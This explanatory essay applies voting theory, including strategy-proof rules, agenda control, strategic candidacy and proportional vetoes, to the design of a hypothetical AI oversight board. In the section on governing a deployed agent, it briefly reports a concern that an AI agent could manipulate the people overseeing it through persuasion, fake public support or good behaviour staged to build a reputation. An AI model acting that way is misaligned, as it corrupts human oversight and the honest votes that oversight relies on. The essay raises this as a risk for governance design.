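A lottery also avoids this problem, because the ballots no longer determine a single winner. If the board draws one member at random and adopts that member's favourite option, nobody gains by lying. The board would choose 7 days with probability 4/11, 30 days with 3/11 and 90 days with 4/11. I doubt any regulator would want to defend a safety rule chosen that way.

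### Does strategic voting do any harm?

Some scholars think the theorem matters less in practice than it seems to because voting strategically is difficult, but that difficulty gives a small board little protection. A strategic voter needs to know roughly how the others will vote and then has to work out a better ballot. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed in 1989 that the second task is computationally hard under some rules. With three options, though, there are only six possible rankings, so a board member could check them all by hand, and members will probably have heard one another's views for months before the vote.

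According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees also reply that some strategic voting is harmless. They call a strategic vote "sincere" when the voter backs a compromise that it prefers to the option that would otherwise win. The two labs that switched to 30 days did this, and the board chose the Condorcet winner.

The Borda count encourages a worse kind of dishonest voting. On the testing question, honest ballots give 30 days 14 points, 90 days 11 and 7 days 8. The regulators want 90 days, so they might rank 30 days last, below 7 days, their true last choice. If three of them do this, all three options have 11 points and the tie-break gives them 90 days. If all four do it, 7 days wins with 12 points. Each regulator therefore has to guess how many of the others will lie, and an outsider who reads the ballots would think that they prefer a one-week test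 to a one-month test. That seems harmful to a body that wants public trust, even when the attempt fails.

### The median, for questions on a scale

Under the median rule, each member names its preferred number and the board adopts the middle one. The board's numbers, in order, are four 7s, three 30s and four 90s. The sixth of the eleven is 30, so the board requires 30 days. If members have unequal votes, the board can count each member's number once for every vote that member holds.

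A lab that wants 7 days can't lower the result by naming 1 day, because the sixth number is still 30. Naming a higher number doesn't help either, because the sixth number would again be 30. If the other members had voted differently, a higher number might move the median, but only up, further from 7. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) states the general condition. When a member replaces its honest number with another, the outcome must either stay the same or move further from the member's best point on the same side. With single-peaked preferences, such a move is never an improvement for that member.

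Groups can't gain by lying either, unlike the two labs under plurality. The median falls below 30 only if someone whose honest answer is 30 or more names a number below 30, and that member would be worse off. A single member also doesn't gain by skipping the vote.

The ordinary median is one of a large family. The economist Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask members only for their best points, and he found all the strategy-proof ones that treat members alike. Each of them adds some fixed votes, known as phantom voters, to the real votes and takes the median of the whole set. For n members there are n + 1 phantoms:

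outcome = median(r₁, …, rₙ, a₀, …, aₙ)

Suppose the charter of an eleven-seat board allows testing periods from 0 to 90 days. Each member submits a number, and the charter fixes 12 constants, called phantoms, in advance. The board adopts the median of these 23 numbers, which is the twelfth when they are sorted.

| Positions of the 12 phantoms | What the rule does | Result on the board |
|---|---|---|
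| 6 at 0 days, 6 at 90 | Picks the ordinary median | 30 days |
| 4 at 0 days, 8 at 90 | Picks the longest period that at least four members think is not too long | 90 days |
| 4 at 0 days, 4 at 7, 4 at 90 | Keeps a 7-day default unless eight members want more or eight want less | 7 days |
| Evenly spaced from 0 to 90 days | Divides the scale roughly in proportion to support | 32.7 days |

The second row shows that a charter can favour caution without giving anyone a reason to lie. The third row is the quota of 8 in another form. It is strategy-proof, but it keeps the board at 7 days, which seven members think is too short.

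Jennings and colleagues show that the rule with evenly spaced phantoms is the only strategy-proof rule that is also proportional. Proportionality concerns cases where every vote is at one end of the scale or the other. If four members want 90 days and seven want none, the result must be 4/11 of 90, or 32.7 days. The actual board gets the same figure because 7 and 30 are both below 32.7, and how far below does not affect the result.

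A drawback of this rule is that its result depends heavily on where the scale ends. If the charter allowed up to 365 days, the phantoms would spread over the longer range and the same eleven votes would produce 90 days. Whoever set the maximum could decide the outcome without voting. The ordinary median stays at 30 days whatever the maximum is.

Moulin's family is complete only if preferences can be lopsided. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, found that more rules are strategy-proof if every member minds a value above its ideal as much as one equally far below. The extra rules can skip parts of the scale, which could be useful if some values aren't feasible. I wouldn't rely on them here, since a lab whose ideal is 30 days would probably mind 50 days much more than 10.

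### Why not take the average?

Every vote affects the average, which may make it look fairer but also lets any member who dislikes the result shift it by exaggerating. The board's honest votes average 43.5 days. If one regulator reports 365 instead of 90, the average rises to 68.5, much closer to the 90 days that regulator wants, while the median stays at 30.

A cap on the reports limits the exaggeration but doesn't stop it. Suppose every report has to be between 0 and 90 days. The regulators already report 90, and the labs report 0. The experts want 30 days, but they also report 0 because the average is above 30. The result is 4 × 90 / 11, or 32.7 days, and nobody can get a result they prefer by changing their report.

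The evenly spaced phantoms produced the same result from honest votes. The results also match with a cap of 365 days, where strategic reports bring the average to 90. A board that likes the average might as well use the phantoms, since it would get the same number and also learn that the experts want 30 days, not zero.

### Where the median can go wrong

The median is strategy-proof only if preferences are single-peaked. Suppose five members want 7 days, two want 30 and four want 90, so that the median is 30. One of the four, a regulator, thinks 30 days is the worst choice because a 30-day test would find little but reassure the public. If this regulator names 7 days instead of 90, the median falls to 7, which the regulator prefers to 30. This view doesn't seem far-fetched, so a board should ask about such preferences before it adopts the rule.

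The median also doesn't reflect how strongly members feel, and on this board the experts decide the result whenever the labs and regulators are on opposite sides of them. A lab can't gain by misreporting its own preference, but it could gain a lot by changing an expert's. If good arguments or the prospect of a job led two of the three experts to favour 7 days, the result would be 7 days. Under this rule, it therefore matters a great deal who appoints the experts and where they can work afterwards.

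### Bundles of yes-or-no questions

Suppose the board has to decide whether labs must report serious incidents within 72 hours, whether to publish test results, and whether outside auditors may inspect model weights. These three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and if members can rank the combinations in any order, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies.

In *Voting by Committees*, Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) identified the rules under which members cannot gain by voting dishonestly. Each question has its own set of winning coalitions, which are groups of members whose support is enough to pass it. The economists call this set of coalitions a "committee". Incident reporting might need any six members, publication might need six including two experts, and access to model weights might need eight including two labs. The main restriction is that adding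 supporters to a winning coalition can never make it a losing one.

Barberà and colleagues proved that these are the only strategy-proof rules under which every package can win, provided members have separable preferences. A member's preferences are separable if whether it favors a measure doesn't depend on what else is in the package. Formally, for any package S that doesn't contain measure x, the member prefers S plus x over S if and only if it prefers x alone over nothing.

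Honesty is safe under these conditions because a vote on publication does not affect the other two questions, and a member who wants publication can only hurt its chances by voting no. The theorem applies to a fixed membership. Berga, Bergantiños and colleagues (2004) found in *Stability and Voting by Committees with Exit* that far fewer rules qualify if members can leave.

Separability fails when questions are linked. Suppose the board votes on a mandatory 90-day test and, separately, on an exemption for models that an outside auditor has approved. The labs oppose the test, but if it passes, they badly want the exemption. If the test fails, they oppose the exemption too, because it would only mean paying for auditors.

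The experts and regulators vote for the test, which passes 7 to 4. The four regulators and one expert support the exemption, but the other two experts and the labs honestly vote no, so it fails 6 to 5. The labs get the test without the exemption, their worst package. If one lab had voted for the exemption, despite its stated preference for having neither measure, all four labs would have been better off.

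The same problem arises in training AI models. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives the example of people rating a model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. If their preferences are separable, meaning that a rater's view on one criterion doesn't depend on the other, a developer can combine the ratings on each criterion independently. But a very helpful answer may unavoidably carry some risk of harm, so raters' preferences may not be separable.

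Even with separable preferences and honest votes, the proposals that pass can together leave everyone worse off. Suppose one proposal charges the labs for all testing, another stops the experts from publishing results, and a third takes away the regulators' power to delay a release. Each proposal gives two groups 1 point and takes 3 points from the third. With a quota of 6, any two groups can pass a proposal, so all three pass. Each group gains 2 points and loses 3, so all eleven members would have preferred to reject everything, even though no one had a reason to vote differently.

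The groups could agree beforehand to drop all three proposals. Each group would then be tempted to break the deal when its favourites came up for a vote, so the board would probably need to vote on the deal as a package. The board would then face the choice among packages that voting question by question was supposed to avoid.

### Several numbers at once

A testing rule usually needs a benchmark score above which a model counts as "frontier", as well as a number of days. The board could set each at the median of members' votes on it. This is strategy-proof if members' preferences on each number are single-peaked, the number of days a member prefers doesn't depend on the score, and the score they prefer doesn't depend on the number of days.

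That is a strong assumption. A lab might accept 90 days of testing if the threshold covered one model a year, but insist on 7 days if it covered every minor update. Its honest answer on the length of testing then depends on the threshold, much as with the exemption.

The options no longer lie on a line, so a Condorcet winner is not guaranteed either. Suppose members judge each combination by its straight-line distance from their favourite, with days and scores measured on comparable scales. If any two of the three groups form a majority, a Condorcet winner exists only when the three groups' favourites lie on one straight line. Otherwise, whatever combination the board picks, including the separate medians, some majority would prefer another.

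Some combinations may also be impossible. The testers might only have enough staff for long tests of a few models or short tests of many, but separate medians could choose long tests of many. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof Voting on Compact Ranges*, showed that median-type rules can still be strategy-proof when some combinations are ruled out, but only if they meet an extra condition, the "intersection property", which ties the rules for the separate numbers together. A charter that sets up each vote on its own would be unlikely to meet this condition by accident.

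One practical answer is to list packages in order from lightest to strictest, each with its own number of days and threshold, and adopt the median of the voters' preferred packages. This makes single-peaked preferences plausible again, but it excludes every package that isn't on the list, so whoever designs the list has a lot of influence.

The problem of several numbers also appears in recent work on AI. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, May 2026) matches the decisions at each stage of building an AI system to known voting problems. The first stage is deciding whether to allow a particular use. For instance, people affected by a system that filters job applications might accept it only if tests show that its bias is low enough.

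They divide this decision into parts. Choosing which measurements to use resembles electing a council, since the group needs a set of winners that represents different interests. They suggest setting the thresholds with median-based methods, which limit the influence of outliers and strategic votes. A board writing its first testing standard would have to choose measurements and thresholds together, which they describe as an open problem on which they know of no earlier work.

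Bachmann and colleagues describe their paper as a framework and don't propose a particular mechanism. Their formal model of a deployed system excludes the company that controls the system from the stakeholders, because the company has powers the others lack. The model therefore doesn't fit an oversight body with seats for labs very well.

### Using payments to keep votes honest

If members can make payments, the body can also use other strategy-proof rules. The best known are the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms, which Jennings and colleagues mention as the standard solution in this case. Each member states how much every option is worth to it, and the option with the highest total wins. A member whose statement changes the result pays an amount equal to the loss this causes the others.

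Suppose a lab values an immediate release at $50 million and the other ten members together value a delay at $40 million. The release goes ahead and the lab pays $40 million. Overstating its value wouldn't reduce the payment and could make the lab pay more than the release was worth to it. But on a real board the richest companies could outbid everyone else, and it isn't clear what a regulator's bid would mean.

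*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026) describes a mechanism for governing an AI agent that is already deployed. In each period, people affected by the agent contribute a special currency towards authorising it or halting it. Each side's support is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, which gives less weight to large contributions. If five people give 4 each to one side and one person gives 36 to the other, the five win with a support of (5 × 2)² = 100 against 36, although they gave only 20 in total.

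The agent receives computing power for the next period if support for authorisation is large enough and exceeds support for a halt by a set margin. A separate safety ceiling that contributors can't raise limits the amount of computing power. If the agent isn't authorised, contributors get their currency back with a bonus that is larger for those who contributed early.

The bonus makes the incentives uneven. People whom the agent harms always want a halt, because they would then receive a refund and a bonus, whereas in a run they would suffer the harm and lose their contribution. Backing a halt is therefore never worse for them than backing authorisation. Now suppose someone benefits from the agent, valuing it at v, and contributes c and would receive a bonus b. That person gains v − c if the agent runs and b if it is halted. Backing authorisation is reliably in their interest only if v is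 at least c + b.

For example, a supporter who values the agent at 10 and contributes 6 gains 4 if the agent runs. If the bonus for a halt is 3, the supporter still prefers a run. If the bonus is 5, the supporter prefers a halt and has a reason to put the currency on that side. Bonuses that are too generous will therefore tend to produce false votes for a halt, which is probably the safer error for an oversight body but could still stop useful systems.

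This result covers only which side people back. Chandra and colleagues rely on an assumption from earlier work on crowdfunding for how much people contribute. They also assume that every contributor is a separate, verified person. Otherwise, because the rule uses square roots, the objector who gave 36 could pose as four people giving 9 each, which would bring their support to (4 × 3)² = 144, enough to beat the five supporters.

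Chandra and colleagues exclude agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, and they consider general-purpose chatbots a poor fit. Their mechanism would be much better suited to an agent that allocates electricity on a local grid. A board therefore wouldn't use it to decide whether a frontier model is safe to release, but could perhaps use it for narrower systems.

Their central concern is that the agent might influence the people who govern it. It could persuade them, organise fake public support, or behave well only to build a reputation. If it succeeded, people would sincerely support the agent, and a rule that rewards honest votes would count their support like any other. They suggest some safeguards, such as basing compensation on verified harm instead of public opinion, but leave the problem open.

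## Manipulation through the agenda and the membership list

A strategy-proof rule gives members no reason to misreport their preferences among the options in front of them. It doesn't determine who writes those options, the order in which the board considers them, or who gets to vote. Someone who controls any of these can often change the result even if every ballot is honest.

### Withdrawing a draft that would have lost

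In the earlier example of the three drafts on auditing, suppose the labs proposed A, the experts B and the regulators C. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the board votes on A against B first and then puts the winner against C, C wins, which is the labs' worst outcome. If the labs withdraw A before the vote, B beats C by 7 to 4, and the labs get their second choice instead of their last.

Changing the procedure only changes which group has an incentive to withdraw an option. If A were going to win, the experts could withdraw B and get C. If B were going to win, the regulators could withdraw C and get A. So with these rankings, any rule that decides by majority when two options remain gives one of the losing groups a reason to withdraw its option.

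Economists call this strategic candidacy, because their models usually involve candidates deciding whether to run. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, asked whether any voting rule prevents it. Applied to drafts, their theorem has these conditions:

- There are at least three possible drafts, and each has an owner who cares which draft wins.
- The owners don't vote.
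- The result depends only on how the voters rank the drafts that are on the table.
- A draft wins if every voter likes it best of those on the table.
- When all the drafts are on the table, no owner can gain by withdrawing one.

Only a dictatorship meets all five conditions. An owner can have any preferences, and these don't affect the votes, so if withdrawing a losing draft changed the winner, some possible owner would gain from withdrawing it. A rule that prevents this must therefore keep the same winner when a losing draft is removed. This makes its choices behave much like those in Arrow's theorem, which the proof uses at one stage.

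On the eleven-seat board the owners do vote, so the second condition fails. Some non-dictatorial rules are then immune, but Dutta and colleagues show that most standard ones are not. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton's 1998 draft paper gives an example of what immunity can require. Three members each table a draft, and a fourth person chairs. If all three drafts stay in, the chair picks the order of the pairwise votes and the three drafters vote. If one drafter withdraws, the chair alone chooses between the other two drafts. No drafter gains by withdrawing, but few boards would want to give a chair that much power.

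Manipulation of the ballot is much easier to prevent when the options lie on a scale. A Condorcet winner still beats every remaining option after a loser drops out, so a rule that always picks it gives losers no reason to withdraw. Brill and Conitzer, in *Strategic Voting and Strategic Candidacy*, show that plurality voting lacks this protection even when preferences are single-peaked. In the vote on testing periods, 90 days wins under plurality if ties go to the longer period. If the labs can remove 7 days from the ballot, their four votes go to 30 days, which wins by 7 to 4. The median rule selects 30 days whether or not 7 days is on the ballot.

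For rival texts, the best result so far concerns Copeland's rule, which picks the option with the most head-to-head victories. In *Strategic Candidacy Equilibria for Common Voting Rules*, Lang, Maudet and colleagues (2025) proved that with an odd number of voters, at least one stable set of entries produces the same winner as a full ballot. A set is stable if no single owner would gain by entering or withdrawing, though owners acting together may still gain. Other stable sets can produce a different winner. The three audit drafts have one victory each, so A wins the full ballot if ties go to A. The pair A and B is stable and also gives A, but the pair A and C is stable too and gives C.

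A charter could set a deadline after which nobody may withdraw a draft. This works best if the deadline falls before members know how the others will vote, since a drafter who expects to lose can withdraw the draft earlier or never submit it. However, a member who finds a serious mistake after the deadline can't remove its own text. The board could instead allow withdrawal with the consent of, say, nine members, or let any other member take over a withdrawn draft. In the first example, the regulators would take over draft A to keep C winning.

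### Tabling a near-copy

Adding drafts to the agenda can manipulate a vote, just as removing them can. Lang and colleagues recall the 1969 referendum on a name for a new Canadian city, where "Lakehead" and "The Lakehead" split the vote and "Thunder Bay" won. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) analyses such near-copies, which voting theorists call clones. Under plurality voting, a clone can take votes from the original and make both lose.

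Under the Borda count, adding a clone of an option can help the original win. With three audit drafts, A beat C by one point. Suppose the regulators, who favour C, propose C2, a slightly worse version that every member ranks just below C. With four drafts, a first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one. C now wins with 22 points, ahead of B with 17, A with 16 and C2 with 11.

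This complicates letting members take over withdrawn drafts, because a board that makes it easy to submit drafts also makes it easy to submit copies. The board could limit each group to one draft, but then a group with two serious proposals would have to drop one. Head-to-head votes handle copies better than points do, because a copy of C loses to every draft that beats C.

### Who sets the order of the votes

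An agenda setter can still exploit a cycle when members look ahead, but may have to order the votes differently. Suppose the board votes on A against B, then on the winner against C. A would lose to C, but B would beat it, so the first vote decides whether C or B is the final outcome. The labs prefer B to C, so they vote against their own draft, A, and B wins.

| Draft held back for the final vote | Winner if members vote honestly | Winner if members look ahead |
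|---|---|---|
| A | A | C |
| B | B | A |
| C | C | B |

Either way, someone who knows how the members will vote can get any of the three drafts adopted.

A chair who can choose each proposal after seeing the last result may do even better. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies this case with voters who look ahead. Suppose draft C is already in force, the chair shares the labs' ranking, and there is time for two proposals. The chair first proposes B. The regulators like C best, but they know that if B fails, the chair will propose it again and the labs and experts will pass it. If B passes now, the chair will propose A next, which the regulators prefer to B. So they vote for B, then for A, and both pass by 8 to 3. The board ends up with A, although seven members prefer C.

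Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the chair always gets its favourite outcome if every other outcome has an alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds in the standard spatial model when a decision has at least three dimensions. It also holds when the chair can attach money or favours to a proposal, unless some member has a veto. The condition fails for the testing period, because no majority wants to move away from 30 days.

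A chair who wants a different testing period has a reason to bundle it with other questions. The chair also benefits from a final deadline. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which members can reopen a decision indefinitely and the chair is much weaker. A board should be suspicious of a chair who insists on settling several unrelated matters by a fixed date.

In *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested real voting data and found that changing the voting order could very rarely make a chosen alternative win. When members vote honestly, a Condorcet winner wins under any order of pairwise votes, so the order matters only when there isn't one. These findings may be less reassuring for a board of three blocs, where the same cycle can keep recurring.

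The order matters more under the successive procedure, which many European parliaments use. The chamber takes one option at a time and adopts it if a majority prefers it to everything still to come. If the eleven-seat board considers 30 days first, only the three experts support it. The board then rejects 7 days, and 90 days wins. If the board considers 7 or 90 days first, it adopts 30 days. Some chambers take the most extreme proposal first, which here would select 30 days, the Condorcet winner.

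Nobody with a stake in the result should set the order, which rules out a chair from any of the three groups. A charter can instead fix a rule before anyone knows what the drafts will be. When the proposals are numbers, taking the most extreme first works well. When they are texts, members would argue about which draft is extreme. Taking the status quo last would favour the existing rule whenever majority preferences cycle under honest voting, and taking drafts in order of submission would reward whoever submits last.

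The alternative is to close the list of drafts and then draw the order by lot. In the auditing example, each draft would win with probability one third, whether or not members look ahead. Nobody could plan the result, but the board would have to admit that a lottery chose its auditing rule. The labs might also still have a reason to withdraw A, since they would then get B for certain and might prefer that to equal chances of all three drafts.

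### Adding and splitting members

The same problem arises with the list of voters. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, discusses it for AI systems that would take their values from society as a whole, and argues that society's combined values can't determine whose values count, because the combination depends on who is included. Similarly, a board's vote on who may vote already needs a list of voters.

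Suppose the labs persuade the board to admit their affiliates as separate members, such as a cloud subsidiary or a lab-funded research institute. Each affiliate wants 7 days of testing. With two affiliates, the median stays at 30 days. With four, the labs and their affiliates hold eight of the 15 votes, and the median falls to 7 days. The outcome changes even though the rule is still strategy-proof and every member has reported its preference honestly.

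Weighted votes offer some protection because a company that splits also has to divide its weight. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) measured the effect in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, using the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik power indices. Suppose three members have two votes each and a decision needs all six. If one member splits into two with one vote each, all four are equally powerful, and the split member's total share of power rises from one third to one half. If a decision needs only five votes, the same split reduces its share to a quarter on the Banzhaf index and a sixth on the Shapley-Shubik index. A two-way split can at most double a member's share on either index.

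That gain can be misleading. In the first case, every member had a veto before the split, and the company still has only a veto afterwards. If its two halves always vote together, they can pass and block the same proposals as the company could before. Splitting is more dangerous when each member also gets something for being a member, such as a seat, a committee place or the basic votes that the International Monetary Fund gives each country.

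The obvious defence is to give each corporate group one vote, but the charter then has to define a group. If it counts only majority ownership, a lab can keep its stake in an ally at 49 percent so that the ally still votes separately. If it counts any shared investor, it may merge competitors that disagree. The board would also need access to ownership records and contracts, and someone to settle disputes about them.

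### When a new member makes an old one stronger

Existing members may also support a newcomer for reasons unrelated to its merits. Brams and Affuso (1976) showed in *Power and size* that admitting a voter can increase an existing member's voting power, even though it would seem to dilute everyone else's influence. They called this the paradox of new members.

For example, the three experts on the eleven-seat board have no power under bloc voting with a quota of 8. If the board admits a consumer group with one vote and keeps the quota at 8, the experts and the consumer group can pass a proposal with either the labs or the regulators. If the other blocs vote at random, the chance that the experts decide the result rises from zero to one quarter. If the board also raises the quota to 9, the chance still rises, to one eighth. The experts therefore have a reason to admit the consumer group even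 if they disagree with it about everything.

Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, calculate that Luxembourg's chance of deciding a vote in the Council of Ministers rose from 2.0 to 5.1 percent when Greece joined the European Economic Community in 1981. Luxembourg kept its two votes and the other existing members kept theirs, but the quota rose from 41 of 58 votes to 45 of 63. Felsenthal and Machover attribute Luxembourg's gains from enlargement mostly to blunders in allocating weights, so an AI oversight board should recalculate voting power before each admission.

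A laboratory experiment suggests that the paradox affects actual bargaining as well as power indices. In *The Paradox of New Members*, Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2007) had students bargain over 120 points. In one version, the members had 3, 2 and 2 votes and needed five votes to agree, which gave the largest member a veto. Another version added a fourth member with one vote, who could join the two-vote members to reach five without the largest member. The two-vote members' average earnings rose from 25.2 to 29.8 points each, even though four people now shared the same total. They formed a winning coalition with only the newcomer in just 12 percent of the games, but having that option seems to have helped them get better offers from the largest member.

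Members can also admit a newcomer to drive out a colleague. Berga, Bergantiños and colleagues (2007), in *An Undominated Nash Equilibrium for Voting by Committees with Exit*, model a society in which a member may vote for a candidate they don't particularly want because a colleague they dislike would leave if that candidate joined. On an AI board, the labs might back a newcomer whom one of the independent experts could not work with, so that the expert would leave.

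### Composition drift

Members' interests can change while the list of names and seats stays the same. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes a concern about "composition drift" at FINRA, in which public representatives acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually moves away from public priorities. This drift would go undetected if the charter only required a count of public seats.

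Under the median rule, the labs need to win over only two of the three experts to get 7 days. Suppose each expert independently has a one in ten chance each year of forming a lasting tie to the labs that changes their vote. The chance that at least two experts have such a tie is about 18 percent after three years and about 37 percent after five. These numbers are invented, but they show why shorter terms help. But shorter terms also make experts start thinking about their next employer sooner and leave just as they become good at the job.

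To limit conflicts of interest, the charter could bar experts from working for a lab for two years before and after their term, and require them to disclose investments and research grants while they serve. The two-year bar would exclude many of the people who know most about testing frontier models. The body might also have to pay former members during the waiting period, because otherwise only people with other income could afford to serve.

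If the board fills its own vacancies, a majority that has drifted can appoint people who agree with it. Outside nominators, such as scientific academies or a panel of judges, would make this harder. They would probably be slower and know less about the work, and the labs would have a reason to lobby them or fund their research. The charter could divide nominations among several institutions with different sources of money, so that capturing one would affect only one expert's seat.

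## Giving each group its share over many decisions

Suppose the seven experts and regulators on the eleven-seat board agree on every question and disagree with the four labs. If the board takes eleven majority votes, the labs lose all eleven. Each vote looks fair on its own, since every member counts equally and nobody could gain by lying. Over the series, though, the labs have no more influence than they would without seats. With four of the eleven seats, they might expect to win about four of the decisions.

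A board can soften this by giving each sizeable group some power to block the outcomes it likes least. It can also keep track of who has won so far and adjust later votes.

### A veto in proportion to size

Voting by chambers lets every group block everything. Hervé Moulin, the economist behind the median rules with phantom voters, proposed a more limited veto in 1981. With m options and n voters, a group of k members can veto this many options:

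v(k) = ⌈mk/n⌉ − 1

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A group can block an option if every member prefers each option in some set to that option, and the group has enough vetoes to strike out everything outside the set. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core. Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option.

The vote on testing periods has three options and eleven voters. The labs have ⌈12/11⌉ − 1 = 1 veto, which blocks the 90-day option. The regulators also have one, which blocks the 7-day option. The experts have ⌈9/11⌉ − 1 = 0 vetoes, so only the 30-day option remains.

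Giving groups vetoes in proportion to their size can rule out the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. In *Computing the proportional veto core*, Ianovski and Kondratev (2020) give an example with 100 people and three options, where 60 people rank the options a, b, c and 40 rank them b, c, a. A majority vote picks a. Under proportional veto, each group can block one option, so the 40 block a, the 60 block c, and b wins. Ianovski and Kondratev think the better answer depends on what the group is choosing. Option a has a good claim to win if the group is electing a president, but as a peace settlement it would probably not stop the fighting. An oversight body's decision looks more like the peace settlement, at least while labs are free to leave.

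The rounding matters a great deal on a small board. In the dispute over the three auditing drafts, the labs veto C and the regulators veto B, but the experts are one seat short of a veto. This ends the cycle, and the winner is draft A, the experts' last choice. If there were four drafts, the experts would have a veto too.

Near-copies of an option are a problem here too. Suppose the regulators add a 91-day option. They rank it second, and every other member likes it slightly less than 90 days. Each group now has one veto. The labs use theirs on 91 days, so 90 days and 30 days both remain.

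The board then needs a way to choose between the surviving options. Ianovski and Kondratev propose "veto by consumption", in which all members eat away at their least-liked remaining option at the same speed, and the last option left wins. In this example, it selects 30 days. Having more than one survivor isn't unusual. In their simulations with eleven voters, three options and random preferences, about 1.4 options survived on average.

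### Vetoes over a package of rules

A board may also adopt several rules at once. Most research on proportional packages tests whether each group gets enough of what it likes. Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, argue that this can be the wrong test when the whole package applies to everyone. The staff of a university department, for example, can't ignore a binding guideline the way guests at a buffet can ignore dishes they dislike.

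Their paper extends Moulin's veto to such packages. If a board of n members adopts s of m drafts, a group needs more than n/(m − s + 1) members for each veto. If the 11-member board adopts five of ten drafts, each veto takes more than 11/6 (about 1.83) members, so the labs and regulators have two vetoes each and the experts have one.

If all four labs rank the same two drafts at the bottom, neither can pass, even if the labs agree on nothing else. If they agree only on which five drafts are the worse half, at most three of those five can pass. An older standard, proportionality for solid coalitions, guarantees a group a number of its shared favourites, but it wouldn't keep out the two drafts the labs all rank last.

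Aziz and colleagues prove that a package meeting their standard always exists. The board can find one by running veto by consumption, adopting the winner, removing it from the list and repeating. Checking whether a package negotiated by members meets the standard is computationally hard in general, but it should be manageable with eleven voters.

Real groups rarely agree perfectly. In *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, Micha and Kizilkaya (2026) study how to represent such groups fairly in ranked lists. An oversight body might need such a list to decide which tests to develop first when it does not know how many its budget will cover. Under the older standard, a group that favours the same set of tests loses its guarantee for that set if a single member ranks an outside test above one of them. Micha and Kizilkaya show that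 the guarantee need shrink by no more than one place for each outside test that disrupts the agreement, and that a smaller reduction is not always possible.

### Weights that change after each vote

Proportional vetoes don't help a minority with yes-or-no questions. With two options, a group needs more than half the members to have even one veto, so the rule is just majority voting. A board that wants to give each group a share of such decisions has to consider several of them together.

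Lackner (2020), in *Perpetual Voting*, introduced a family of rules that use past results to give each group its share over many decisions. In each round, members approve one or more options. One of the rules, Perpetual Consensus, gives every member a weight of 1 at the start and picks the option whose supporters have the largest total weight. On a board of eleven, the winning option's supporters then lose a total weight of 11, split equally among them, and every member gains 1. Ballots from members whose weight is zero or less don't count until their weight rises above zero.

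If the labs and the other seven members disagree every time, the series runs as follows.

| Decision | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs' total weight | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Others' total weight | 7 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| Winner | Others | Labs | Others | Others | Labs | Others | Labs | Others | Others | Labs | Others |

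The labs lose the first vote by 7 to 4. Their total then rises to 8, while the others' total falls to 7 + 7 − 11 = 3, so the labs win the second. They win four of the eleven decisions, after which every member's weight is back to 1 and the cycle repeats. The rule doesn't require a list of who belongs to which group. If one lab starts voting with the regulators, its weight counts toward their side.

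The protection for a single member with unusual views is much weaker. Lackner's guarantee for Perpetual Consensus allows one member of an eleven-seat board to lose up to 38 decisions in a row, which would take more than nine years at four decisions a year. Another rule, Perpetual Reset, limits the losing streak to 19 decisions, but it doesn't reliably give groups their proportional share.

Lackner also simulated 20 voters, split into groups of 6 and 14, making 20 decisions. A third rule, Perpetual Quota, did best overall in these and most other simulations. It aims to satisfy each voter with a frequency roughly proportional to the popularity of that voter's views. Ordinary approval voting did badly, as did a lottery that lets randomly chosen voters decide.

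Perpetual Consensus counts every decision as equally important, which gives power to whoever sets the agenda. When the labs lead by 8 to 3, the chair could put a trivial question on which the two sides disagree ahead of an important one. The labs would win the trivial question, the rule would deduct 11 from their total, and the others would lead by 10 to 1 when the important question came up. The labs could protect themselves by not voting for what they want on the trivial question, but then their votes would no longer reflect their views.

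### Equal shares of a fixed budget

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) adapts the method of equal shares from elections with several winners to a series of decisions. Each member gets a budget of 1 to spend over the series, and with n members and T decisions, each decision costs n/T. The supporters of an option split its cost as equally as their remaining budgets allow, and the board picks the option for which the largest payment by any one supporter is smallest.

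With eleven members and eleven decisions, each member has a budget of 1 and each decision costs 1. The seven experts and regulators can buy a decision for 1/7 each, while the four lab members would have to pay 1/4 each. So the seven win the first seven decisions and use up their budgets, and the labs win the last four. Each group gets its proportional share, but the labs may not be willing to wait that long. Everyone also knows in advance which decisions the labs will win, so the chair could put the least important questions last.

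Chandak and colleagues prove that, under this method, if a group agrees on every decision and is large enough to deserve a certain number of them, at least one of its members will approve that many. The guarantee is weaker for a group that agrees only some of the time. Suppose the four labs agree on the first seven decisions and then want four different things. They lose the first seven, and each lab then wins one decision on its own. A stronger standard would require at least one lab to approve two decisions, because the labs' 4/11 share of the seven decisions they agreed on is about 2.5.

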